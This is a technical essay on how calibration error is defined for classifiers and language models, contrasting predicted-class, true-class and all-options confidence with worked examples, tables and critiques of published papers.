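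| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.60 |

Log loss and the Brier score are both best for the honest report in the second row, but neither is zero there, so neither measures calibration alone. Zhu and colleagues explain that a strictly proper score splits into three parts. The first is the uncertainty that no model could remove. The second, the grouping loss, arises when questions with the same reported probabilities have different true probabilities. Only the third part measures miscalibration, by comparing the reported probabilities with the frequencies among questions that received the same report.

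In the example, the miscalibration part of the log loss is zero for the honest report and 0.46 for the report of 0.97, which equals the difference between their scores. Log loss can therefore use *t* without the problem described above, since it never groups questions by *t*.

Raman and colleagues observed that their calibration metrics correlated with accuracy for the models they plotted. This is expected for the mean of *t*, because it is the accuracy of sampled answers. The mean of *t* is reasonable to report, but not as a measure of calibration.

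### *t* in training

Computing ECE from *t* seems to be rare in published work. A brief search of preprints found no study that reports it, but the search did not cover code, where using the wrong index would be an easy mistake.

The closest example is a training method for image and text classifiers. Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, started from focal loss, a variation on log loss:

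$$-(1-t)^{\gamma} \ln t$$

When γ is zero, this is ordinary log loss. Raising γ generally weakens the pressure to increase *t* on examples the model already classifies well, which reduces overconfidence. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to adjust γ automatically, depending on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

In their first version, they sorted validation images into bins by *m* and measured the accuracy in each bin. They then compared each training image's *t* with the accuracy of the bin that *t* fell into, raising γ if *t* was higher and reducing γ if *t* was lower. They used *t* because the loss acts directly on it during training, and because it becomes the same as *m* on the training images as training accuracy approaches 100%.

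This version reduced calibration error, though an existing method did much better. Ghosh and colleagues then replaced *t* with the mean of *m* in the validation bin, to compare *m* with accuracy on the same images, and the results were similar or slightly better. They preferred the second version because *m* could already match accuracy on the validation images while *t* on the training images was still far from it. Their final method builds on the second version, and they report the standard ECE. Even their first version never measured accuracy in bins sorted by *t*, so it avoided the step-shaped diagram.

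*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) uses the word "confidence" for *t* itself, averaged over training. It defines an example's confidence as the average probability that a model gives to the example's true label during training, and uses this to sort the training data. Examples with high values are easy to learn, while those with low values are hard to learn and often have the wrong label. Using *t* is sensible here because the labels are available and the aim is to describe the examples. But a confidence of 0.9 in this sense doesn't mean that the model should be right 90% of the time.

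### Predicting a model's mistakes

The best case for *t* as a measure of confidence comes from research on failure prediction, which aims to detect a model's wrong answers so that a person or another system can take over. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) argue that *m* is poorly suited to this because it is always the largest probability, and so is often high even when the model is wrong. They propose using *t* instead, which they call "true class probability".

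They plotted both values for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The values of *m* for right and wrong answers overlapped considerably, while the values of *t* hardly did. They also present the two facts derived above as guarantees that an answer is right if *t* is above 1/2 and wrong if *t* is below 1/*K*. There is no guarantee between these values, but the researchers found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in that range. They suggest that this may be because modern networks are overconfident.

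Calculating *t* requires the answer key, which makes the clean separation less impressive. Corbière and colleagues also consider the ratio *t*/*m*, and say that its guarantees are stronger. Provided there are no ties, the ratio equals 1 on every right answer and is below 1 on every wrong one. This is true of any model, even one that guesses at random, so an evaluator could separate the answers equally well by marking them.

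What makes the proposal useful is that the researchers don't rely on knowing *t* when the model is in use. They train a second network, called ConfidNet, to estimate it:

1. They train a classifier in the usual way and then freeze it.
2. They feed the features from its second-to-last layer into ConfidNet, a stack of five layers that returns a number between 0 and 1.
3. They train ConfidNet on images with known labels to minimise the squared difference between this number and *t*.
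4. They fine-tune ConfidNet together with a copy of the classifier's earlier layers. The original classifier stays the same, so its predictions do too.

ConfidNet can then estimate *t* for a new image without the label. In one example, the classifier misclassified a digit with *m* = 0.60, and ConfidNet estimated *t* as 0.45. For a digit that the classifier identified correctly with *m* = 0.82, ConfidNet's estimate was 0.89.

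*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper by the same researchers, tested the method again and averaged the results over five runs. Its main measure was AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which here shows how well low confidence identifies errors. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Images and classifier | AUPR, using *m* | AUPR, ConfidNet | AUROC, using *m* | AUROC, ConfidNet |
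|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | 47.25 | 59.72 | 97.28 | 97.89 |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 36.08 | 45.45 | 98.49 | 98.72 |
| SVHN digits, small convolutional network | 46.20 | 48.64 | 92.93 | 93.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 53.72 | 91.18 | 92.05 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 85.85 | 87.17 |

ConfidNet did better than *m* in every row. Its AUPR gains were large on the simplest images and about 2 points on SVHN and CIFAR-100, while its AUROC gains were never much more than 1 point.

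Corbière and colleagues' table contains an exception to their claim that their method, ConfidNet, beat the others in every setting. On CIFAR-100, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, was 0.108 for ConfidNet and 0.101 for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and combines the results.

The researchers also tried training the second network to predict directly whether the classifier was right. The next table combines these results with those for *m* from the 2019 paper. CamVid consists of road scenes, and the model labels every pixel.

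| Images | AUPR, using *m* | AUPR, trained on right or wrong | AUPR, trained on *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.18 | 50.00 | 50.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 47.95 | 49.94 |
| CamVid | 48.53 | 48.96 | 50.51 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, more than half of the improvement over *m* came from training a second network, and the rest from using *t* as its target. On CamVid, most of the improvement came from using *t*. Corbière and colleagues think *t* works better because it carries more detail than a label of right or wrong, which matters when there are few errors to learn from. These results seem to me the most persuasive evidence for *t*, though they support it as a training target and not as a way of measuring calibration.

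The shortage of errors is also the method's main limitation. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.56% of its training images right but only 65.96% of the validation images, so the training set contained relatively few errors. Training ConfidNet on held-out images helped slightly there. On MNIST, where the held-out images contained even fewer errors, doing so reduced the simple network's AUPR from 59.72 to 38.22, well below the result for *m*.

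The 2020 paper also applied estimated *t* to a second task, in which a model labels new road scenes and then trains on the labels it is most confident about. At every level of selectivity, choosing labels by estimated *t* selected fewer wrong labels than choosing them by *m*. The version of ConfidNet used for this task had extra components, including one that helped it adapt from computer-generated scenes to real ones.

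### What a perfect estimate of *t* would give

Both papers test how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and neither shows that ConfidNet's output is calibrated. There is reason to expect that it isn't. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average value of its target among similar inputs. For the calibrated model from the start of this section, the average value of *t* is 0.52, so a perfect ConfidNet would output 0.52 on every question, although the model is right 70% of the time. If the targets were instead 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the network would correctly learn 0.70.

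Even the ranking of answers by confidence can be wrong. Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.5 each to two options on one question, and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the four options on another. The expected value of *t* is 0.50 on the first question and 0.42 on the second. A perfect ConfidNet would therefore assign higher confidence to the first answer, although the second is more likely to be right.

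This agrees with Chow's rule, which Zhu and colleagues cite. If the true probabilities are known, the best policy is to reject an answer when the highest of them falls below a threshold. For a model that outputs the true probabilities, the highest one is *m*. Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities, so a second network could improve on *m*, but its ideal output is still the probability that the chosen answer is correct.

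Corbière and colleagues also remark that *t* corresponds to the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which they describe as a proper scoring rule. Cross-entropy, which here is the same as log loss, is proper, but *t* itself is the linear score, which is not.

### Later tests of ConfidNet

The method worked less well when Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) applied it to ImageNet, a much larger set of images, in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*. About 16% of the classifier's predictions were wrong, and in the paper's illustration, a network trained to estimate *t* classified all the wrong ones as trustworthy.

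Their thresholds made this result more likely. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy only if the estimate of *t* was below 1/*K*, which is 0.001 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. An estimate that averages over similar images will rarely be that low. But networks trained directly on right and wrong answers, with a threshold of 0.5, also accepted nearly all the errors, so the low threshold probably doesn't fully explain the result. Luo and colleagues attribute it to the small share of errors in the training data and the difficulty of telling them apart from right answers. Zhu and colleagues warn that such methods may fail when the classifier makes few or no mistakes in training.

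Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. The table gives their results, multiplied by 1,000, for convolutional networks on test images similar to the training images. Lower values are better.

| Images | Using *m* | ConfidNet |
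|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 62.3 | 143 |
| BREEDS (objects and animals) | 8.19 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 10.1 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 |

ConfidNet was better on three sets and worse on the other three. It halved the figure on the tissue samples, where results varied widely between runs, and more than doubled it on the wildlife images. When the researchers included images that differed from the training data, none of the published methods they tested beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range.

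Their results also show why the choice of measure matters. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout let through fewer errors overall because it made the classifier itself more accurate.

Jaeger and colleagues found a problem that can make *m* look worse than it is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very high softmax probabilities can round to exactly 1 and can then no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of *m* for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, was 0.859 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.949 at 64-bit. The effect was small for convolutional networks, so it probably doesn't explain the gains Corbière and colleagues reported. It could matter more for instruction-tuned language models, which often put nearly all the probability on one letter. None of these studies tested ConfidNet on language models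 answering multiple-choice questions.

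## Counting the probabilities of all options

An evaluator can also use every probability the model gives. Each one is then a separate forecast that the option is correct, so a four-option question yields four forecasts. On the nitrogen question, they are 0.644 for A, 0.087 for B, 0.237 for C and 0.032 for D. Only A is correct. The model is calibrated in this sense if, for every value of *p*,

$$P(\text{option is correct} \mid \text{probability of that option} = p) = p$$

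The four forecasts include *t* and the probabilities of the wrong options, which a calibration test also needs. Because *t* is always among them, this definition is easy to confuse with the true-class definition. Suppose the calibrated model from the previous section, which always gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, answers 100 questions.

| Probability | All options | Of these, correct | True options only | Of these, correct |
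|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 | 70 (100%) |
| 0.1 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 30 | 30 (100%) |

When the evaluator counts all the options, both frequencies match the forecasts. Keeping only the true options discards the 300 forecasts for false ones, and every remaining forecast looks too low because their options are all true. As with grouping, the evaluator may select forecasts by anything the model stated, such as which option it ranked highest, but not by the answer key.

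When all options are counted and each question has one correct option out of *K*, the average forecast and the share of options that are correct are both always 1/*K*. The overall signed gap between them is therefore zero for every model. Overconfidence appears only as high probabilities that are too high and low probabilities that are too low.

The probabilities for one question's options depend on each other, because they sum to 1 and only one option is correct. A test of 1,000 four-option questions therefore gives 4,000 probabilities, but much less information than 4,000 separate questions would. Anyone calculating a margin of error should resample whole questions, not single options.

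### Pooled, class-wise and whole-vector calibration

The condition above is pooled, meaning that a probability of 0.1 for option A goes in the same group as a probability of 0.1 for option D. Class-wise calibration requires the condition to hold for each class *k* separately:

$$P(\text{option } k \text{ is correct} \mid p_k = p) = p$$

In a multiple-choice test, the classes are usually the letters. If a model gives D a probability of 0.1 on 200 questions, D should be correct on 20 of them.

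Calibration of the whole probability vector is stricter still. It compares only questions on which the model gave the same complete list of probabilities:

$$P(\text{option } k \text{ is correct} \mid \text{list} = (p_1, \dots, p_K)) = p_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Silva Filho and colleagues call this multiclass calibration and note that it implies both class-wise and predicted-class calibration. This is because the weaker conditions merge questions with different lists of probabilities into larger groups, and probabilities that are right in every small group are also right on average in the larger ones.

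Class-wise calibration covers every option, but it does not guarantee predicted-class calibration. Liu and JaJa (2020) state otherwise in *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, but Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 cases and three classes, labelled A, B and C here.

| Cases | Probabilities of A, B and C | Times A, B and C were correct |
|---|---|---|
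| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class A has a probability of 0.4 in the second and third rows, and it is correct in 8 of those 20 cases, or 40%. Every other class probability also matches how often that class is correct. But the *highest* probability is 0.4 in the first and third rows, where the top class is correct in only 7 of 20 cases, or 35%. Class A is correct less than 40% of the time in the third row, where it is the model's choice, and more than 40% of the time in the second, where it is not. These errors cancel in class-wise calibration because it pools the two rows.

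This can happen only when *m* is 0.5 or less. An option with a probability above 0.5 must be the model's choice, so the pooled test and the predicted-class test examine the same options above 0.5. Silva Filho and colleagues also describe such cases as rare.

The reverse failure, in which the probability of a model's first choice is calibrated but the probabilities of the other options are not, is easier to produce. Suppose a model always gives the four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, and that its first choice is correct 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time. Its predicted-class calibration is perfect, but its second choice is correct a third as often as predicted, and one of the two options it gave zero probability is correct on 20% of questions.

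The table summarises which kinds of calibration imply which when there are at least three options.

| A model with this calibration | Predicted-class | Pooled | Class-wise | Whole-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Class-wise | only for *m* above 0.5 | yes | – | no |
| Pooled | only for *m* above 0.5 | – | no | no |
| Predicted-class | – | no | no | no |

When a question has two options, class-wise and whole-vector calibration are equivalent, but predicted-class calibration is weaker. Silva Filho and colleagues incorrectly state that all three are equivalent in this case. The earlier model with 80% confidence, whose errors for A and B cancelled, passes the predicted-class test on true-or-false questions but fails the class-wise one.

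### Measuring the error over all options

Class-wise ECE calculates an ordinary ECE for each class and averages the results:

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{b} \frac{n_{bk}}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b,k) - \text{conf}(b,k)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of questions on which the probability of class *k* falls in bin *b*. A pooled ECE puts the probabilities of all classes into one set of bins. With the same bins, it is never larger than class-wise ECE, because errors for different classes can cancel.

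In *Full-ECE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for pooling when the classes are all the tokens in a model's vocabulary. In their test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the tokens never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times, which is too few to estimate a separate error for each. When they varied the number of bins from 5 to 500, the standard deviation of class-wise ECE was more than 40% of its mean, compared with about 8% for the pooled measure.

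The letters on a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning, which is a better reason to pool them than rarity, since each letter on a four-option test is normally correct on about a quarter of the questions. But pooling can hide position bias, so it is useful to report class-wise ECE by letter alongside the pooled figure. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) proposes a statistical model of answers to multiple-choice tests, with one parameter for how concentrated a language model's probabilities are and others for its preference for each position.

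Whole-vector calibration is much harder to measure. Four probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth can form 286 different lists that sum to 1, so a test of 1,000 questions would have fewer than four questions per list on average.

Published formulas also differ in scale. Dividing by the number of options, *K*, gives an average error per option, but Liu and colleagues divide only by the number of samples, which makes the result *K* times as large. Liu and JaJa's formula divides by *K*, yet they report an error of 50% for one network on CIFAR-100. The formula cannot give more than 2% there, because the differences between the probabilities and the outcomes for one image add up to at most 2 and are averaged over 100 classes. They probably added up the classes' errors instead of averaging them.

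### What the top option leaves out

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give the main argument for counting every class. They point out that ECE is based on reliability diagrams designed for two outcomes, so when there are more than two classes, it leaves *K* − 1 of the *K* class probabilities unchecked. Their example is a physician who cares about the second or third most likely disease. The invented model above would badly mislead this physician, despite its ECE of zero.

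They also found that as more of the labels in the data were wrong, the models became less confident and their second and third choices were correct more often. ECE then became a worse approximation of the error over all classes. Something similar should happen on hard multiple-choice tests, because a model's lower-ranked options contain only 5% of the correct answers when its accuracy is 95%, but 60% when its accuracy is 40%.

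The paper's experiments support this argument less strongly than its reasoning does. Nixon and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to many versions of calibration error, then scored each result with ordinary ECE. On ImageNet, the average ECE was 0.038 when the fitted version used only the top probability and 0.043 when it used all of them. Fitting separately by class made a bigger difference, raising the average from 0.021 to 0.059. Scoring with ordinary ECE favours versions that resemble it, so the test can't show which measure is better, but it does suggest that counting all the classes changed the fitted temperature only slightly.

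Counting every probability also has a drawback. When there are many classes, most softmax probabilities are tiny, and Nixon and colleagues warn that these can dominate the score. They suggest ignoring probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. This selection is legitimate because it doesn't use the answer key, but it can hide serious errors. In the invented example, it would drop both options that the model had wrongly ruled out.

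Four-option tests can have the same problem if a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. Three-quarters of its forecasts are then close to zero, and most of them are right. Reporting the error separately for high and low probabilities would avoid this without discarding any forecasts.

### Two definitions in one paper

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic, uses both the all-options and the predicted-class definitions. It tests base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The models are now outdated, but the paper shows how easily a reader can confuse the two definitions.

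They drew their calibration charts in three steps:

1. They listed the probabilities of all options on all questions, whether the options were correct or not.
2. They sorted the probabilities and divided them into ten bins of equal size.
3. For each bin, they plotted the mean probability against the share of options that were correct.

On a four-option test, only a quarter of the probabilities in such a chart belong to options the model chose.

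The glossary describes the charts as using all predictions, "not just predictions for the correct answer". Read literally, this implies that other researchers plot *t*. The appendix shows that the intended contrast is with researchers who include only the top prediction, and cites Guo and colleagues, among others, as doing so.

For ECE, however, Kadavath and colleagues used only the top prediction, because they took this to be the convention. They kept the same binning rule, averaging the distances between confidence and accuracy over ten equal-sized bins. Because the charts and the ECE use different sets of probabilities, a reader can't work out the reported ECE from the charts.

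They note that counting all the options makes ECE smaller. One would expect this from an overconfident model, because if its top probability is 0.12 too high on average, the other three are too low by 0.12 in total, and the average error over the four options is only 0.06. It isn't a general rule, though, since the invented model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 has a predicted-class ECE of zero and a pooled ECE of 0.10.

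Under both definitions, calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt contained five worked examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for them. But calibration was worse when the models had to write out the full text of an answer instead of its letter.

One of their charts is class-wise. It plots the calibration of option D alone in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, after they replaced that option with "none of the above". Calibration became much worse, and the models strongly avoided D even when it was correct. It makes sense to examine D separately here because it has the same meaning in every question. A pooled chart would have mixed its errors with those of the three ordinary options.

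Kadavath and colleagues also turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false ones. They took the correct answer and one random wrong answer from each question, then asked the model whether each was true. They used the answer key to select the options, but the test is still fair because the model makes a new forecast for each statement. Reusing the original option probabilities would be unfair because removing two wrong options from each question makes the remaining options correct more often. For the calibrated model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the selected options at 0.7 would be correct 87.5% of the time and those at 0.1 would be correct 25% of the time.

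### The GPT-4 calibration figure

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains a similar pair of charts. They compare GPT-4 on part of MMLU before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the caption, the bins contain the model's confidence "in each of the A/B/C/D choices for each question", so the charts pool all the options. The caption calls the vertical axis accuracy, but it must be the share of options in each bin that are correct, not the share of questions the model answered correctly.

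The ECE shown in the charts is 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. OpenAI doesn't explain in the caption how it calculated these numbers. If they come from the plotted bins, they are not comparable with the predicted-class ECE in most other studies. By the same reasoning as above, a model that was overconfident throughout, with a pooled ECE of 0.074 on four-option questions, would have a predicted-class ECE of about 0.15. If OpenAI instead followed Kadavath and colleagues and used only the top option for ECE, 0.074 is directly comparable. Either way, post-training made calibration much worse, provided that both charts use the same method.

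The GPT-4 chart that Nori and colleagues published in the same month uses only the selected answers. A chart of selected answers to four-option questions cannot have a point at 0.2, because *m* is at least 0.25. In OpenAI's chart, a point at 0.2 mostly represents options the model did not select.

### Later uses

When a question can have several correct answers, there is no single *t*, so counting every option is the natural approach. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) introduced JEEBench, a problem set that includes such questions. The researchers sampled several responses from GPT-4 and defined the confidence in an option as the share of responses that included it. In their example, four responses choose A and B, no option, B alone, and A and C, so the confidences are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D, which sum to more than 1.

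GPT-4 was slightly overconfident at high confidence and slightly underconfident at low and medium confidence. The method may cause some of the underconfidence, because the example divides by all four responses, including the one that chose nothing. Dividing by the three usable responses would raise the confidence in A and B to 0.67.

For questions with one correct answer, some researchers, including Michael and colleagues, use the predicted-class convention even when they have the probabilities of all options. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, reported both predicted-class and class-wise ECE for four chat models whose calibration had worsened because of training on human preferences. To restore calibration, they trained the models further on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They also tried temperature scaling, and compared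 the two methods on 2,000 new questions from the same three sources.

For a version of Llama 3.1, further training gave a much lower predicted-class ECE than temperature scaling (0.024 compared with 0.113) but a higher class-wise ECE (0.058 compared with 0.034). The same reversal occurred in the other three models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms existing techniques, but on these questions it does so only for predicted-class calibration. A remaining preference for certain letters could explain the pattern, because errors for different letters can cancel in the predicted-class figure. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the training, the same method had the lower ECE on both measures for three of the four models.

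Xiao and colleagues also show that counting every option doesn't prevent a useless model from getting a perfect calibration score. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that gives every option 25% has zero error on both measures. When they trained a model to reduce calibration error alone, it moved towards this solution, with an ECE close to zero and an accuracy of 25%.

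## How the choice changes calibration values and rankings

Three invented models show how much results can differ between the definitions. All three answer four-option questions with 70% accuracy. Model A, the calibrated model from earlier, always gives its first choice a probability of 0.7. Model B always gives its first choice a probability of 1, and Model C always gives it 0.4. Each model divides the remaining probability equally among the other three options, each of which is correct on 10% of the questions.

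| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first choice | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Probability of each other option | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ECE calculated from *m* | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ECE calculated from *t* | 0.24 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ECE over all options | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean *m* minus accuracy | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Mean *t* minus accuracy | −0.18 | 0 | −0.36 |

With *m*, A is perfectly calibrated, while B is overconfident and C is underconfident by the same amount. With *t*, B ranks first, A second and C last. A developer who relied on the *t* ranking would pick B, which assigns 100% confidence to every answer but gets three questions in ten wrong.

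Measuring calibration over all four options gives the same ranking as predicted-class confidence but halves the calibration errors. The errors on the other three options add up to only as much as the error on the predicted option, so averaging over all four gives half the predicted option's error.

The values for *t* follow a simple pattern. On a right answer, *t* falls short of 1 by 1 − *m*. On a wrong answer, the true option has a probability of (1 − *m*)/3, and all of it counts as error because the accuracy in that bin is zero. For any model of this kind with 70% accuracy, if right and wrong answers fall into separate bins,

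$$\text{ECE from } t = 0.7\,(1-m) + 0.3\,\frac{1-m}{3} = 0.8\,(1-m)$$

This falls steadily as *m* rises, and nothing special happens at 0.7, where the model is calibrated.

### The difference between the signed gaps

The two signed gaps are linked by an exact formula for any model and any number of options. Since *t* equals *m* on every right answer, only the wrong answers can separate their means. If *e* is the error rate, then

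$$\text{mean of } m - \text{mean of } t = e \times (\text{mean of } m - t \text{ on wrong answers})$$

Subtracting accuracy from both means doesn't change the difference between them, so the gap for *t* is the gap for *m* minus that difference. Model B has an error rate of 0.3, and its errors have an *m* of 1 and a *t* of 0, so the difference is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which exactly cancels the overconfidence measured with *m*. Model C has the same error rate, but *m* exceeds *t* by an average of only 0.2 on its errors, so the difference is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

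The correction is therefore largest for models that make confident mistakes, which are the models it is most important for a calibration test to detect. The mean of *m* is never below the mean of *t*, so if the mean of *t* is above the accuracy, the model must be overconfident on average. If the mean of *t* is below the accuracy, the model could be overconfident, underconfident or calibrated.

### Reversed rankings on two-option questions

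With two options, the error calculated from *t* has an even simpler form. Suppose that there are no ties and no bin contains values on both sides of 0.5. A right answer has *t* = *m*, which is above 0.5, so it goes into a bin where accuracy is 1 and adds an error of 1 − *m*. A wrong answer has *t* = 1 − *m*, which is below 0.5, so it goes into a bin where accuracy is 0 and also adds an error of 1 − *m*. Averaging over all the questions gives

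$$\text{ECE from } t = 1 - \text{mean of } m$$

Accuracy does not appear in the result. An evaluator could calculate this "calibration error" without marking the test.

If the model is overconfident in every bin, its ordinary ECE is the mean of *m* minus accuracy. The two errors then add up to the error rate:

$$(\text{mean of } m - \text{accuracy}) + (1 - \text{mean of } m) = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

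When two such models have the same accuracy, the one with the lower ECE by *m* must have the higher ECE by *t*. For example, suppose both are right 80% of the time, and their mean confidences are 0.85 and 0.99. The first model has an ECE of 0.05 by *m* and 0.15 by *t*, while the second has an ECE of 0.19 by *m* and 0.01 by *t*.

Published averages show the same reversal. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) tested several sizes of BLOOM, an open language model, on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Three sizes had almost the same accuracy. The last two columns were recalculated from the paper's averages, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

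| Model | Accuracy | Mean *m* | Mean *m* minus accuracy | 1 minus mean *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | 62.81 | 69.97 | 7.16 | 30.03 |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 61.62 | 72.50 | 10.88 | 27.50 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 61.77 | 76.12 | 14.35 | 23.88 |

The largest model was the least overconfident, but it would have the highest error if the evaluator used *t*.

### When comparisons survive

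On two-option questions, ECE from predicted-class confidence *m* (ordinary ECE) and ECE from true-class confidence *t* rank models the same way if the models have equal accuracy and are underconfident in every bin. Ordinary ECE is then accuracy minus the mean of *m*, and ECE from *t* is larger by exactly the error rate. For example, two models with 80% accuracy and mean *m* of 0.75 and 0.60 have ordinary ECEs of 0.05 and 0.20, and ECEs from *t* of 0.25 and 0.40. If one of two equally accurate models is overconfident and the other underconfident, the overconfident one always has the lower ECE from *t*, however large its ordinary ECE.

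Unequal accuracy can also make the rankings agree. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, the small model OPT-125M scored 62.00% with a mean *m* of 90.96%, and Mistral-7B scored 80.83% with a mean *m* of 94.78%. Mistral-7B was overconfident by 14 points and OPT-125M by 29. Mistral-7B would also have the lower error by *t* (5.2 compared with 9.0). The two definitions rank these models the same way because the models' accuracy differed much more than their confidence. A researcher who compared only models like these might conclude that the choice of definition makes no difference.

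With more than two options, the reversal is only a strong tendency, because *t* also depends on how the model divides probability among the options it rejects. Suppose two four-option models are each right 70% of the time. One gives its first choice 0.80 and shares the rest equally. The other gives its first choice 0.82 and puts all the rest on a second choice, which is correct whenever the first is wrong. The second model has the higher ECE whether it is computed with *m* (0.12 compared with 0.10) or with *t* (0.18 compared with 0.16). Its accurate second choice increases its ECE under *t*, because any probability on the true option counts as error when the model is wrong.

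Predicted-class and all-options calibration agree more often. On two-option questions, the probabilities above 0.5 are the values of *m*, and those below 0.5 mirror them, so the two ECEs are identical if the bins are symmetrical around 0.5. With four options, the two measures can rank models differently. The earlier model that gives 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 has a predicted-class ECE of zero and an all-options ECE of 0.10. A model with the same accuracy that gives 0.73 to one option and 0.09 to each of the others has a predicted-class ECE of 0.03 and an all-options ECE of 0.015, so the first model ranks higher on predicted-class calibration and the second on all-options calibration.

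### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a clean test of the two definitions of confidence because it changes confidence but not accuracy, so any change in calibration error must come from confidence. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

Suppose a model with 70% accuracy always assigns a probability of 0.97 to its first choice and 0.01 to each of the other three options. A temperature of 2.35 changes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1, which are perfectly calibrated if the other three options are correct equally often.

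| Temperature | Probability of the first choice | ECE from *m* | ECE from *t* | ECE over all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.97 | 0.270 | 0.024 | 0.135 |
| 2.35 | 0.70 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.246 | 0.437 | 0.123 |

The correct repair makes the error computed with *t* ten times as large. An evaluator who chose the temperature to minimise that error would keep lowering the temperature, because the error approaches zero as the model approaches complete certainty. In the earlier table, the Brier score is better at 0.70 than at 0.97, which matches the ranking by *m*.

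Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of repair to a model they had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, which they thought unsurprising because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct. Their charts count all the options. If they had plotted *t* instead, the same adjustment would probably have appeared to make calibration worse.

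More recent models respond similarly. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to three instruction-tuned models on MMLU and measured predicted-class ECE. They compared the usual method, which fits the temperature to questions with known answers, with their own method, which needs no answers. Their method chooses a temperature that brings the tuned model closer to its better-calibrated base model. It compares the two models' final probabilities and how steadily each model favours its answer through the later layers. The layer comparison counts for more on questions where the models' predictions split sharply at an intermediate layer.

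| Model | ECE before scaling | Temperature fitted with answers | Temperature fitted without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The Qwen model's Brier score also improved with the fitted answers, from 0.388 to 0.326. The paper does not report *t*, but a higher temperature always lowers *t* on right answers, so an ECE calculated from *t* would very probably have risen in all three models.

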